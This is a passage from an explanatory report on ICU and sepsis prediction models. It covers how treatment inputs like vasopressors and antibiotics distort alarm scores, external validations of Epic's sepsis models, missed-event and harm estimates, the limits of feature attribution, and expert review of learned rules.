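If changing a treatment entry barely affects the score, the model may still depend on treatment through linked entries, such as the culture order that accompanies an antibiotic. The team should therefore also change the treatment entry and its linked entries together. Artificially worsening a patient's vital signs is a separate experiment, used to estimate missed events.

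### Retraining without treatment inputs

Developers can refit the model without its treatment inputs, using the same patients and settings, and compare the two versions. *MIMIC-Sepsis* (Huang, 2025) describes a benchmark built from 35,239 ICU patients with sepsis, with tasks that include predicting death, length of stay and the onset of shock. Adding treatment variables such as vasopressors, fluids, ventilation and antibiotics substantially improved performance.

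The gain could come from treatments that indicate severity or, when the model predicts the onset of shock, from inputs that are also part of the label's definition.

Combining retraining with the pre-treatment cut helps distinguish these explanations. In the first invented audit, sensitivity was 70% overall and 25% before the first order. Suppose the model is retrained without antibiotic and culture orders and reaches 55% overall and still 25% before the first order, with the same number of false alarms. In that case, the orders helped only after staff had acted, and the hospital loses little by removing them. If sensitivity before the first order instead falls to 15%, some of the removed inputs carried useful early information, perhaps from treatment for an earlier illness.

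If performance does not fall at all, the model may still depend on clinicians' decisions. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) cite a finding that patients with abnormal white blood cell counts had, on average, better three-year survival than patients with normal counts from tests at unusual times. The time of a test can therefore reveal a doctor's concern even when the result is normal. Yang and colleagues add that a single removal experiment cannot establish how much clinical judgement contributed. Removing inputs in groups is more informative, starting with drug orders, then test orders, then counts and times of measurements.

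Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, training models on first-day hospital charges, together with patient and hospital details, for 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals. Charges show which tests, drugs and services a patient received but contain no vital signs, laboratory results or notes. The AUROC for predicting death in hospital was 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used the full electronic record. For predicting a stay of a week or longer, the AUROCs were 0.82 and 0.86, respectively.

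The comparison is indirect because the published model came from two other hospitals and had a full 24 hours of data. The result shows how well a model can do with little more than a record of clinicians' actions. It does not show that the published model relied on those actions, since charges also partly reflect how ill a patient is. A hospital can build the same kind of benchmark for its own alarm by training a simple model on orders and their times. If the alarm does no better than this benchmark, the hospital has little evidence that the alarm adds anything to what staff already suspect.

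### Comparing hospitals with different prescribing

A model that depends on local treatment habits should do worse where those habits differ. Version 1 of the Epic model performed differently across hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled AUROC of 0.65 from three studies, below the range of 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The heterogeneity index was 99.7%, so chance explains almost none of the variation between the results.

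Prescribing is only one possible cause of such variation. In the four-system study of version 2, the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. The sites also differed in how common sepsis was, how quickly their laboratories returned a blood count and the share of cases that began in the emergency department (from 38.9% to 71.5%). The team thinks the model is better at finding infections present on arrival than those that develop in hospital. That alone could produce large differences between sites with identical prescribing.

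A team can isolate the effect of treatment by running two fixed versions of the model at each site, one with drug inputs and one without. Hüser and colleagues did this with their respiratory alarm, and only the version with drug inputs did badly in Amsterdam. Differences in the patients or the laboratory should usually affect both versions, so a drop in the performance of only one suggests a problem with the drug inputs. The team should also measure how prescribing differs, for example by comparing how many patients with a mean pressure of 60 to 65 mmHg receive a vasopressor within an hour at each site. Otherwise, it cannot tell whether prescribing differs enough between the sites to test the model's dependence on treatment.

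Similar results across sites are reassuring only if the sites treat patients differently. Kamran and colleagues point out that US quality measures encourage hospitals to treat sepsis early. A model that depends on prompt antibiotic orders could therefore perform well in several American health systems and still fail in an ICU where doctors wait for culture results.

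## Estimating missed events and harm

In the invented audit of 100 cardiac arrests and deaths, the alarm missed 28 of the 40 events in patients on vasopressors. If it had caught 80% of them, as it did in untreated patients, it would have missed 8. The difference of 20 is a rough first estimate of the extra misses associated with treatment. Staff may have noticed many of these patients without the alarm. Estimating harm from this number takes several more steps, most of which have little data behind them.

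### From a silent alarm to an injured patient

Suppose a woman with septic shock is on norepinephrine overnight, and her nurse has doubled the dose to keep her mean pressure at 70 mmHg. The model's score stays low because her pressure looks normal. With no alert for her, the nurse goes to another patient first. A doctor reviews her and changes her antibiotic at 05:00 instead of 02:00, and by morning her kidneys have failed.

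Alarm fatigue can cause the same delay even when the model works. After a week of false alarms, a nurse who hears an alarm at 02:00 may finish what she is doing before she looks.

Researchers have often counted events that had no alarm. They have also measured how deaths rise with delays in treatment, although mostly in observational studies rather than trials. The steps between a missing alarm and delayed treatment, where staff take the silence as reassurance and reassess the patient late, are much harder to measure because hospital records don't show why a nurse did not go to a bedside.

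### ICU models and artificially worsened patients

An archive contains few patients with any given kind of severe deterioration, so an ordinary test set may not show how a model responds to it. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) created their own test patients in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*. The models they studied use 48 hours of ICU data to predict death in hospital and were trained on 21,139 stays from MIMIC-III or 30,681 from the eICU database.

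The team copied the records of real survivors whose vital signs were in a healthy range, then altered the copies. In some, they moved one vital sign to a dangerous level and held it there for all 48 hours. In others, they changed two or six vital signs at once. These altered copies made up most of their 177,507 test patients.

The researchers also created records for 12 artificial patients who got worse over time. Software repeatedly calculated which small change to a healthy record would most increase one model's error, then made that change. Two doctors reviewed all 12 patients and agreed that the models should predict a high risk of death for them.

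The main comparison covered logistic regression and two versions of a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes measurements in time order. One version, the channel-wise LSTM, processes each type of measurement separately before combining them. The table shows how often each model predicted a high enough risk.

| Test patients | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
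|---|---|---|---|
| One vital sign at a dangerous level | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several at dangerous levels | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| Worsening over 48 hours | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

Across the three models, that is 44% of the worsening cases. The LSTM may have done best on these cases because the team used it to generate them. Pias and colleagues report that 66% of cases overall went unrecognised.

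A body temperature below 34 °C raised the channel-wise model's predicted risk to 8% at most, below its 22% threshold. When six vital signs were dangerously high, logistic regression gave every patient a lower risk than the healthy record the team had started with. A linear model like this one can only raise or lower risk steadily as a measurement increases, so it cannot learn that very low and very high temperatures are both dangerous. A transformer, a newer type of neural network, responded better but still missed very slow breathing and high fever. Giving deaths more weight in training, or adding artificial examples of them, helped little.

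The 66% comes from research models that predict death over a whole hospital stay, not from alarms in clinical use, so it does not estimate how many ICU patients an alarm would miss. Doctors also reviewed only 18 of the test patients. The team labeled the rest from published normal ranges, so a patient with an abnormal glucose counted as a death even though many such patients survive. And the test patients with only one abnormal sign are unrealistic, because someone who breathes dangerously slowly for two days will not keep a normal oxygen saturation.

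The study did not examine medication, so it does not show that medication caused the failures. The team points out that most training values lie near the middle of the range and that patients who died had fairly similar readings to those who survived. Treatment could be one reason. Staff correct a very low glucose quickly, so the archive contains few patients who had one for long, and many of those who had one briefly went home. The channel-wise model also gave almost no risk to 15 combinations of Glasgow Coma Scale scores that indicate severe injury. Sedation could explain some of these results, because many sedated patients later wake up. Nobody has tested either explanation on these models.

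A hospital could adapt the method to test whether a model responds less to deterioration when a patient is on a vasopressor. It would edit the records of 100 patients on the drug and 100 similar patients who are not, so that they all show the same decline over six hours, with blood pressure and urine output falling and lactate rising. If the alarm sounds for 70 of the untreated patients and 35 of the treated ones, the model responds less to the same decline when the drug is present. The team should run the treated records twice, once with a fixed dose and once with a rising dose, because a nurse would normally increase the dose as the pressure fell.

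### The first Epic sepsis model

Much of the evidence on missed events in real patients concerns Epic's products. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested version 1 of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019. Epic has since replaced this version, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they show how to count missed events.

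Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 843 of them and missed 1,709, or 67%. Its AUROC was 0.63. Kamran and colleagues later found a similar AUROC, 0.62, at the same hospital for scores calculated before patients met the sepsis criteria.

Staff had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 septic patients whom the model flagged. The model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations in total, so staff would have had to evaluate 38 flagged patients to find one with sepsis whose antibiotics were late.

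The count of 1,709 may leave out septic patients whose infection nobody recognised. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis either from diagnosis codes combined with abnormal measurements or from public health surveillance criteria, which depend partly on cultures and antibiotics.

Version 1 uses antibiotics as an input, so a septic patient who has not received any lacks one input that can raise the score. This could explain the misses, and Kamran's pre-treatment results are consistent with it. However, Wong and colleagues did not test this explanation, so their study does not show that medication caused the misses.

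The 67% miss rate may not hold at other hospitals. Tuttle and colleagues cite AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations of version 1 of the Epic sepsis model. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. ICUs have many such patients, so the model might also do worse there, although the comparison was between hospitals, not units.

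The 2026 paper *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined 22 studies with 2.3 million patients at 34 sites, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts death on the ward or an unplanned move to the ICU, had a pooled AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic replied that most of the studies tested its first-generation models and that its current sepsis model can be adapted to each hospital.

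These pooled AUROCs cannot be converted into a number of missed patients, and they do not separate the effect of medication from other causes of poor performance. The Deterioration Index also has a treatment-linked label, since patients move to the ICU only if staff decide to transfer them and a bed is free.

### Sepsis in children's emergency visits

A 2026 study in *JAMA Pediatrics* tested Epic's pediatric sepsis model on 166,943 emergency visits at eight New York sites. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports that 189 of the children had sepsis within 24 hours of arrival. The model identified 36% of them, and its positive predictive value was 3%. The table shows these percentages as approximate numbers of patients, alongside the Michigan results.

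| | Adults in hospital (Wong and colleagues) | Children in emergency departments |
|---|---|---|
| Stays or visits | 38,455 | 166,943 |
| With sepsis | 2,552 | 189 |
| Caught | 843 | about 68 |
| Missed | 1,709 | about 121 |
| Flagged in total | 6,971 | about 2,300 |
| Flagged for each case caught | 8 | about 33 |

The children's total could be from about 1,900 to 2,700 because the 3% is rounded. The article also reports a sensitivity of 30% for early detection, which would be about 57 children. Sensitivity was only 22% in Black children and was also lower in children under five and in smaller hospitals.

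The model had a *negative predictive value* of 99%, meaning that 99% of children without an alert did not have sepsis. TechTarget correctly concludes that clinicians can be nearly certain that such a child is not septic, but they could be nearly certain before the model ran, because only about 1 child in 880 had sepsis. A model that never raised an alert would have a negative predictive value of 99.9%. With the approximate numbers in the table, the absence of an alert lowers a child's estimated risk from 1 in 880 to about 1 in 1,360.

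The same calculation for the Michigan adults gives a sepsis risk of 6.6% before the model ran and 5.4% for patients it did not flag, so a nurse who is reassured by the absence of an alert is relying on a difference of about one percentage point.

The paediatric researchers warn that relying on such a system "may provide a false sense of security" and delay assessment when no alert appears. The concern is reasonable, but they did not test it. They reported how often the model was right, not how staff reacted to it.

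Epic objects that the researchers identified sepsis by the Phoenix criteria, while its model uses different criteria, and that each hospital configures the model for its own patients. A different definition would change the number of missed cases, but it would be less likely to explain why the model did worse for Black children at the same sites.

The reported results don't show whether medication caused any of the misses. Vasopressors are unlikely to explain most of them, since few children are already on one when they arrive in an emergency department. Paracetamol given at home could hide a fever, but checking this would require a record of what parents gave and when.

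### When alarms are too frequent

Counts of false alarms measure how much work an alarm creates, but not how tired of it staff become. Measuring this fatigue requires tracking whether nurses respond more slowly or less often as alerts accumulate, which a hospital can do using the times at which staff open or dismiss each alert.

Treatment adds to the number of alerts that staff can ignore. In the Michigan data, 660 of the 843 correctly flagged septic patients had received antibiotics in time. Those alerts counted as successes, but staff who receive alerts about infections a doctor has already treated mostly learn that alerts contain nothing new.

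The usual remedies for excessive alerts, a higher threshold and muting, can both cause missed events. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found a high alert burden with version 2 and recommends ways to silence repeated alerts. In the Tufts simulation, however, an eight-hour mute also removed useful alarms. For a patient on norepinephrine, a mute that starts when the doctor first responds can still be active when the dose begins to rise again.

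### From late treatment to harm

Dutta and colleagues cite research in which each hour of delay in treating sepsis was associated with a 4% increase in mortality. Confounding could explain part of this association, because doctors treat obvious cases first, and patients with vague symptoms may differ in ways that affect their survival. But the sickest patients often get treatment soonest, so the true effect of delay could also be larger than 4%.

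For example, in a hypothetical ICU, an alarm misses 100 septic patients in a year. Staff still recognise 80 of them promptly but treat the other 20 three hours late. If their risk of death would have been 25% with prompt treatment, and each hour of delay multiplies that risk by 1.04, the delay raises it to about 28%. Among the 20 patients, this increase amounts to about 0.6 extra deaths a year.

This figure is relative to a better alarm that would have caught all 20. To find out whether the alarm did harm, the hospital has to compare it with having no alarm. Suppose that for 10 of the 20, staff would have acted on time if they had not been relying on the alarm. That reliance then caused 0.3 deaths a year. For the other 10, the alarm failed to help but didn't make things worse.

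The number of misses in this calculation comes from an ordinary audit and the effect of delay from observational data, but the 80 and the 10 are guesses. The result depends heavily on them. If staff promptly recognise only 50 of the missed patients rather than 80, the first estimate rises from 0.6 to 1.6 deaths. A hospital can improve on the guess of 80 by checking missed patients' records to see when staff first acted. It can estimate the 10 only by comparing care with and without the alarm.

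Only some of the misses are related to a drug, which adds another uncertain step to the estimate. None of the studies of missed events above traces a patient's injury to a medication artifact or confounder. To establish such a case, a hospital would first need the model's stored scores. It would also need a test showing that the alarm would have sounded without the drug's effect, and evidence that staff waited because no alarm sounded. Reviewers would then have to judge whether earlier treatment would probably have prevented the injury.

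### Evidence that alarms help patients

An alarm that misses many patients can still help save others. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compared 6,217 septic patients from before and after two emergency departments introduced the COMPOSER model. After the introduction, in-hospital mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected, a relative reduction of 17%.

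A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes over the same period, such as in staffing, training or the mix of infections. Labels that depend on treatment can also make mortality appear to improve. Suppose a hospital has 200 septic patients a year and 30 of them die, or 15%. A new alarm prompts doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for 50 mildly ill patients, who now meet the definition of sepsis, and one of them dies. Mortality falls to 31 in 250, or 12.4%, although the alarm has saved nobody. COMPOSER's requirement of at least four days of antibiotics should limit this effect but may not remove it.

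Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 septic patients at five hospitals whom the TREWS alert had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for severity, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when none did. All of these patients had an alert, so the study measured differences in response speed, not the effect of having an alert. Part of the mortality difference could arise if clinicians respond faster to clearer cases, or on quieter shifts when all care is better.

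Automated rapid-response alerts have somewhat stronger support. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020) evaluated a system for patients outside the ICU at 19 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in California, where nurses at a remote centre reviewed the alerts before contacting the hospital's own team. The hospitals started using the system at different times, so an unrelated change is less likely to explain the result. Among patients whose scores reached the threshold, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower where the system was running. The remote nurses may account for much of this reduction, and they also spared ward staff many false alarms.

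Epic cites a 2025 study from Atlanta in which children with sepsis received intravenous fluids faster after the hospital introduced its model. This appears to be *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), which covers two emergency departments where an alert led staff to hold a brief team meeting about the child. Giving fluids faster doesn't by itself show that more children survived. In the kidney-injury trials that Logan Ellis and colleagues describe, for example, alerts changed what doctors did without helping patients.

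The TREWS and Kaiser comparisons include only patients for whom an alarm sounded, so they cannot show harm to patients for whom it did not. COMPOSER's comparison covers all patients labeled septic, but the average outcome can improve while one group does worse. If an alarm saves ten patients who were not on a vasopressor, but two who were on one die because it delayed their care, total deaths still fall by eight. To detect this harm, a hospital has to compare outcomes separately for patients who were already on treatment when the alarm should have sounded.

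## Why clinicians do not notice the dependence

ICU staff may not notice that an alarm often stays silent for patients on norepinephrine, even though they look after such patients every day. They see only the alarm's output, usually for one patient at a time, and dependence on treatment is a pattern across many patients.

### Nothing to inspect

A nurse who responds to a false alarm finds the patient well and learns that the alarm was wrong. Staff get no such prompt to check when an alarm fails to sound. If the patient then gets worse, they have little reason to look up the model's earlier scores, because very ill patients deteriorate in every ICU.

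Explanations don't solve this if the software shows them only with alerts. *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an ICU warning system that displays the reasons for each alert beside the patient's vital signs. In a test on MIMIC-III records, the system warned of 1,045 of 2,529 episodes of instability. Staff would have had neither an alert nor an explanation for the other 1,484.

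A score that is always on the screen makes the dependence slightly easier to notice. A nurse who has just doubled a patient's norepinephrine could wonder why the score is still 4%, but only if she looks at it.

### One nurse's share of the evidence

In the invented audit of 100 events, the alarm caught 12 of the 40 events in patients on vasopressors and 48 of the 60 in other patients. Suppose the audit covers a year in a unit with 50 nurses, and one nurse is looking after the patient at each event. If nurses are assigned at random, about 45% of them see none of the 40 events in patients on vasopressors, and 36% see exactly one. The alarm has a 70% chance of missing that one event. The chance would still be 20% if the alarm worked as well for patients on vasopressors as for others, so a nurse who has seen only one miss can't tell whether the alarm is faulty or the miss was bad luck.

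Doctors cover more patients than nurses do, but they change shifts and hand patients over. For *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024), Clark, Wragg and colleagues interviewed seven ICU doctors and nurses in Bristol, none of them consultants. One doctor said that staff sometimes think they have made a decision until someone points out a drug the patient was given or an abnormal blood test. Another said that after time away from the unit, it is hard to work out a long-stay patient's current problem. If staff can overlook a drug in one patient's chart, they are unlikely to notice how that drug affects an alarm across dozens of patients, most of whom they never met.

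Staff may also disagree about how ill a patient is, which makes an odd score harder to recognise. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) used ratings from 11 consultants at a Glasgow ICU, who had each rated the same 60 examples from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). The consultants based their ratings on blood pressure, heart rate, oxygen saturation, inspired oxygen and the doses of adrenaline (epinephrine) and noradrenaline (norepinephrine). The team trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings and ran all 11 models on 2,600 examples from the Bern data. Agreement between pairs of models averaged a Cohen's kappa of 0.255, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

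That figure compares the models, not the consultants' ratings. Each model learned from only 60 examples and matched its consultant's ratings 50% to 77% of the time, so some of the disagreement probably comes from the training. But the importance of each input also differed between the models. If one consultant sees a moderate dose of noradrenaline as a sign of danger and another sees it as routine, a low score for a patient on the drug will seem wrong to only one of them.

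### Good test results and undisclosed inputs

Published test results rarely make anyone suspicious, because the test patients usually come from the same hospital as the training patients and share its prescribing habits. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) note in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* that the internal test data for their model for children on ventilators contained the same correlations as the training data. The model's AUROC was 0.817 on the internal test data and 0.791 in a second children's ICU.

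Vendors may not disclose a model's inputs. Staff then can't tell whether an alarm at 09:30 used the antibiotic order that a doctor placed at 09:20. The doctor may take the alarm as independent confirmation of her suspicion of infection, even if her own order triggered it.

Even if a vendor publishes a model's inputs, the drugs among them seldom look out of place. Most intensive care doctors would be reassured, for example, to see heart drugs rank highly in circEWS. But the ranking doesn't show whether the drugs matter because they indicate severe illness or because they help define the label.

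### How feature attribution works

*Feature attribution* divides a model's score among its inputs. One widely used method, SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. It starts from the model's average score and gives each input a contribution, so that

score = average score + contribution 1 + contribution 2 + …

Suppose a model has two inputs, lactate and whether the patient is on norepinephrine. A man on norepinephrine has a lactate of 3.4 mmol/L, and the model gives him a risk of 12%, below the alarm threshold of 15%. To explain his score, the software fixes different inputs at his values, takes the rest from a reference group of patients, and calculates the model's average output each time.

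| Inputs fixed at his values | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Lactate | 22% |
| Norepinephrine | 8% |
| Both | 12% |

If the software adds lactate first, the score rises by 12 points, from 10% to 22%, and norepinephrine then lowers it by 10. If it adds norepinephrine first, the score falls by 2 points and lactate then raises it by 4. SHAP averages each input's effect over the two orders, which gives +8 points for lactate and −6 for norepinephrine. Adding these to the starting score of 10% gives the final score of 12%. With more inputs, the software averages over every possible order or approximates that average.

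The drug entry can change this man's score by more than the 6 points a reader might infer. The 22% is an average over reference patients with and without norepinephrine. If half of them are on the drug, the model's score for a lactate of 3.4 without norepinephrine must be 32%, because the average of 12% and 32% is 22%. Changing the drug entry from "yes" to "no" would then raise the score by 20 points and trigger the alarm.

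Feature attribution can also hide a model's dependence on treatment by splitting the contribution between correlated inputs. If a model uses an antibiotic order and the accompanying culture order interchangeably, each may get half of their combined contribution, and both may rank below a vital sign that contributes less than the two orders together.

### Three explanations for the same contribution

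A screen beside the man's bed might show that norepinephrine lowered his score by 6 points. A model could have learned this from very different training data.

| In the training data | Why the drug lowers the score | What it means for him |
|---|---|---|
| Very ill patients received the drug and most recovered because of it | Treatment masking: few treated patients had a recorded event | His low score assumes that treatment keeps working |
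| The hospital gave small doses routinely after surgery | Severity: most patients on the drug were only mildly ill | The score is too low if he has septic shock |
| The label was the start of a vasopressor, so patients already on one counted as negative | Leakage: the drug entry gives away the label | The score says little about how ill he is |

SHAP gives −6 in each case because it uses only the model and a set of reference inputs, not the reasons doctors prescribed the drug or what would have happened without it. To choose between the explanations, a doctor would need the label's definition and records of which patients received the drug, but the screen shows neither.

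A positive contribution is just as hard to interpret. ICU nurses know that patients on norepinephrine are severely ill, so they expect the drug to raise the score. But the increase could come from the severity of the illness or from a label that the drug helps to define.

### Explanations that change within five minutes

An ICU alarm recalculates its score every few minutes, so its explanations also have to make sense over time. In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) applied 14 attribution methods to a neural network that predicts circulatory failure up to 12 hours ahead, using 231 inputs at five-minute intervals from the Bern data. They compared the explanations of predictions made five minutes apart for two patients who each spent seven days in the ICU.

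With SHAP-based methods and several others, the inputs that appeared important changed sharply between the two predictions. These methods also tended to assign almost all the importance to the latest readings, so a doctor could not use them to see when a norepinephrine infusion had begun to affect the score. Some methods that delete or shuffle readings assigned importance to readings taken after the prediction, which the network had not used.

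Two newer methods, which learn which parts of a record matter by blurring or replacing the rest, did better. Their explanations changed gradually and highlighted inputs before the failure began. But developers can require these methods to produce smooth explanations, so a smooth explanation may not be accurate.

The evidence is thin because Yadav and Subbian judged the results by eye in only two patients. They also compared moments during circulatory failure, although the prediction task excludes patients already in failure. An abrupt change is sometimes correct, since starting a vasopressor can immediately meet the last remaining criterion for this label. They present attribution as a tool for developers and leave its use at the bedside to future work.

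### Clinicians with a biased model

Even if explanations are hard to interpret, clinicians might still catch one that points to something plainly irrelevant. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment, published in *JAMA* in 2023 and described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In the experiment, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read short descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

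Each clinician first assessed two patients without help, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. For the next six patients, they also saw a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heatmap of the areas of the chest X-ray behind the prediction.

| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations |
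|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, explanations reduced the loss by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped somewhat or done slight harm. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about four points below their baseline.

The biases in the experiment were not medication artifacts. One model, for example, gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia, and its heatmap highlighted low bone density. A drug in a list of reasons looks far more relevant than bone density, so clinicians might find misplaced reliance on a drug harder to spot. But ICU staff know a great deal about vasopressors and may question a low score for a patient on a high dose. The experiment can't settle whether reliance on a drug is harder to spot. It also measured how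 people respond to wrong advice, whereas a missed alarm gives them no advice.

Direct replications are hard to find. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* includes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction and to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation, but the gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The result supports the idea that explanations add little to a prediction, but doesn't show whether they protect against a biased model.

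*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* tested more directly whether doctors read explanations critically, by shuffling the contributions among the inputs in ten cases without telling the doctors. An ICU could do the same in simulated cases, for example by swapping the contributions of norepinephrine and potassium, and count how many staff object.

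### ICU doctors with treatment advice

Experiments in intensive care suggest that doctors do not automatically follow software's advice. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 ICU clinicians to think aloud while treating real sepsis cases with advice from a model called the AI Clinician. The model sorts patients into 750 states and recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor for each.

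The clinicians fell into four groups. Some ignored the model's advice throughout, and others relied on part of it in every decision. A third group accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. The rest followed one part of a recommendation while changing or delaying another. Explanations made the clinicians more confident in their decisions and in the model's usefulness, but did not appear to change how often they agreed with the model.

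If a model has learned from confounded treatment records, making clinicians more confident without changing their decisions is a poor result. Errors are also harder to trace when clinicians follow only part of the model's advice. If a doctor follows the vasopressor advice but halves the recommended fluid and the patient gets worse, it is hard to tell whether the advice or the doctor's change was at fault.

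In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tested what doctors look at when AI advice is dangerous. In a simulation suite, 19 ICU doctors wearing eye-tracking glasses assessed a mannequin and chose doses of fluid and norepinephrine. They then saw a safe or unsafe recommendation with four kinds of explanation, and could change their doses.

Doctors looked at the AI screen more when its advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 for safe advice. Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. The explanations drew 94 fixations for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, but the study was too small to draw conclusions from that difference. The doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but their ratings of each type of explanation did not match how much they had looked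 at it. A hospital that asks staff whether they find an alarm's explanations useful may therefore learn little about whether they use them.

The doctors' final vasopressor doses differed from the unsafe advice by an average of 0.30 µg/kg/min and from the safe advice by only 0.04. This suggests that doctors can reject a bad dose when they see one, with or without an explanation. But when an alarm does not sound, they have no dose to reject.

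### Asking experts about rules

In some studies, clinicians do better when they review a model's general rules instead of its output for one patient. Doctors recognised the asthma problem in the pneumonia project because one method had produced a readable rule, and risk curves can reveal similar patterns. Gennatas and colleagues described a systematic method for such reviews, called *expert-augmented machine learning*, in *PNAS* in 2020.

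Digitale and colleagues used the method to predict whether a child on a ventilator would be successfully off it 12 hours later. The steps were as follows:

1. Software built small decision trees and turned them into rules. Each rule defines a subgroup, such as children under 10 with a breathing rate below 30.
2. A statistical filter removed rules that added little, leaving 46 of 96.
3. Twenty-five doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists compared each subgroup with the full training sample and rated its chance of successful extubation, from "much higher" to "much lower".
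4. The team ranked the rules by these ratings and again by the subgroup's actual success rate, then took the difference between the two ranks.
5. They divided each difference by the standard deviation of the ratings, so that a disagreement with the data counted for more when the experts agreed with one another.
6. They refitted the model, either reducing the influence of the disputed rules or dropping the most disputed ones.

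The most disputed rule described lightly sedated children who had been on a ventilator for 12 hours. In the training data, none of them came off it successfully within the next 12 hours, so the rule ranked 1st, meaning the lowest chance of success. The experts ranked it 43rd. The standard deviation was 0.65, so the disagreement score was about −65.

Digitale and colleagues think the 12 hours may have misled the experts into picturing children whom staff already considered ready for extubation. But the same rule had a 40% success rate in the second ICU, so the 0% rate in the training data was a poor guide too. Developers can use a large disagreement to choose which rule to investigate, but not to decide whether the experts or the data are wrong.

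The second most disputed rule involved children with a median coma score of 4, compared with 8 in the full sample. Their chance of a good outcome was higher in the data than in the experts' estimates. Sedation might explain this, since it lowers the score in children who will breathe well once the drug wears off, but the team did not test this.

Dropping the three most disputed rules lowered the AUROC in the original ICU from 0.817 to 0.814 and raised it in the second ICU from 0.791 to 0.799. The team says the gain is unlikely to matter clinically. They also had no separate data for deciding how many rules to drop, and both ICUs belong to the same academic health system.

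Gennatas and colleagues had a clearer success. Their review revealed a miscoded variable and a hidden confounder, according to Digitale and colleagues. Trojan, Laurenzi and colleagues (2024) add that the experts' input improved predictions on a different sample but not on the original test set (*Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients*). This would be expected if the original test data shared the training data's faults.

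Trojan and colleagues also found that experts are better at judging rules than at writing them. They studied 214 cancer patients, and most of the data came from a smartphone app, not an ICU. The rules an expert wrote to predict unplanned hospital visits caught none of the recorded visits. Rules learned from the data caught 19%, with a precision of only 5%, but two cancer specialists understood them and could suggest improvements.

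### A rule review with no drugs in it

Wang and colleagues used expert review on a larger scale to predict circulatory and respiratory instability within three hours. They trained a model on second-by-second vital signs from 1,702 ICU patients in Guangzhou and extracted 3,198 rules, which a statistical filter cut to 389. Three clinicians scored how plausible each rule was. Selection based on these scores and on accuracy left 180 rules, and a panel of 15 experts then revised their conditions.

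On the MIMIC-III records, the reviewed system had an F1 score (a combination of sensitivity and precision) of 0.53, compared with 0.48 for the original model at the threshold chosen to maximise this score. At that threshold, the original model caught more events (1,109 compared with 1,045) and gave a longer median warning (40 minutes compared with 20). The review mainly made the alarms more precise. Some of the researchers work for Mindray, which makes the monitors used in Guangzhou, so an independent evaluation would be valuable.

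The rules use only heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and oxygen saturation, and none includes a drug. Yet 72% of the MIMIC-III patients with an event received vasoactive drugs, as did 33% of those without one. An expert can judge whether falling blood pressure with a rising heart rate is a plausible warning sign, but can't tell from the rule how many of the patients were on norepinephrine. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that treatment can alter the readings, and that they counted patients as having no event if early treatment had saved them.

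The 15 experts also reviewed the cases in which each rule had raised an alert. They could see what was wrong with a false alarm, but these cases did not include the events that no rule had caught.

### Why rule review can succeed where a bedside explanation fails

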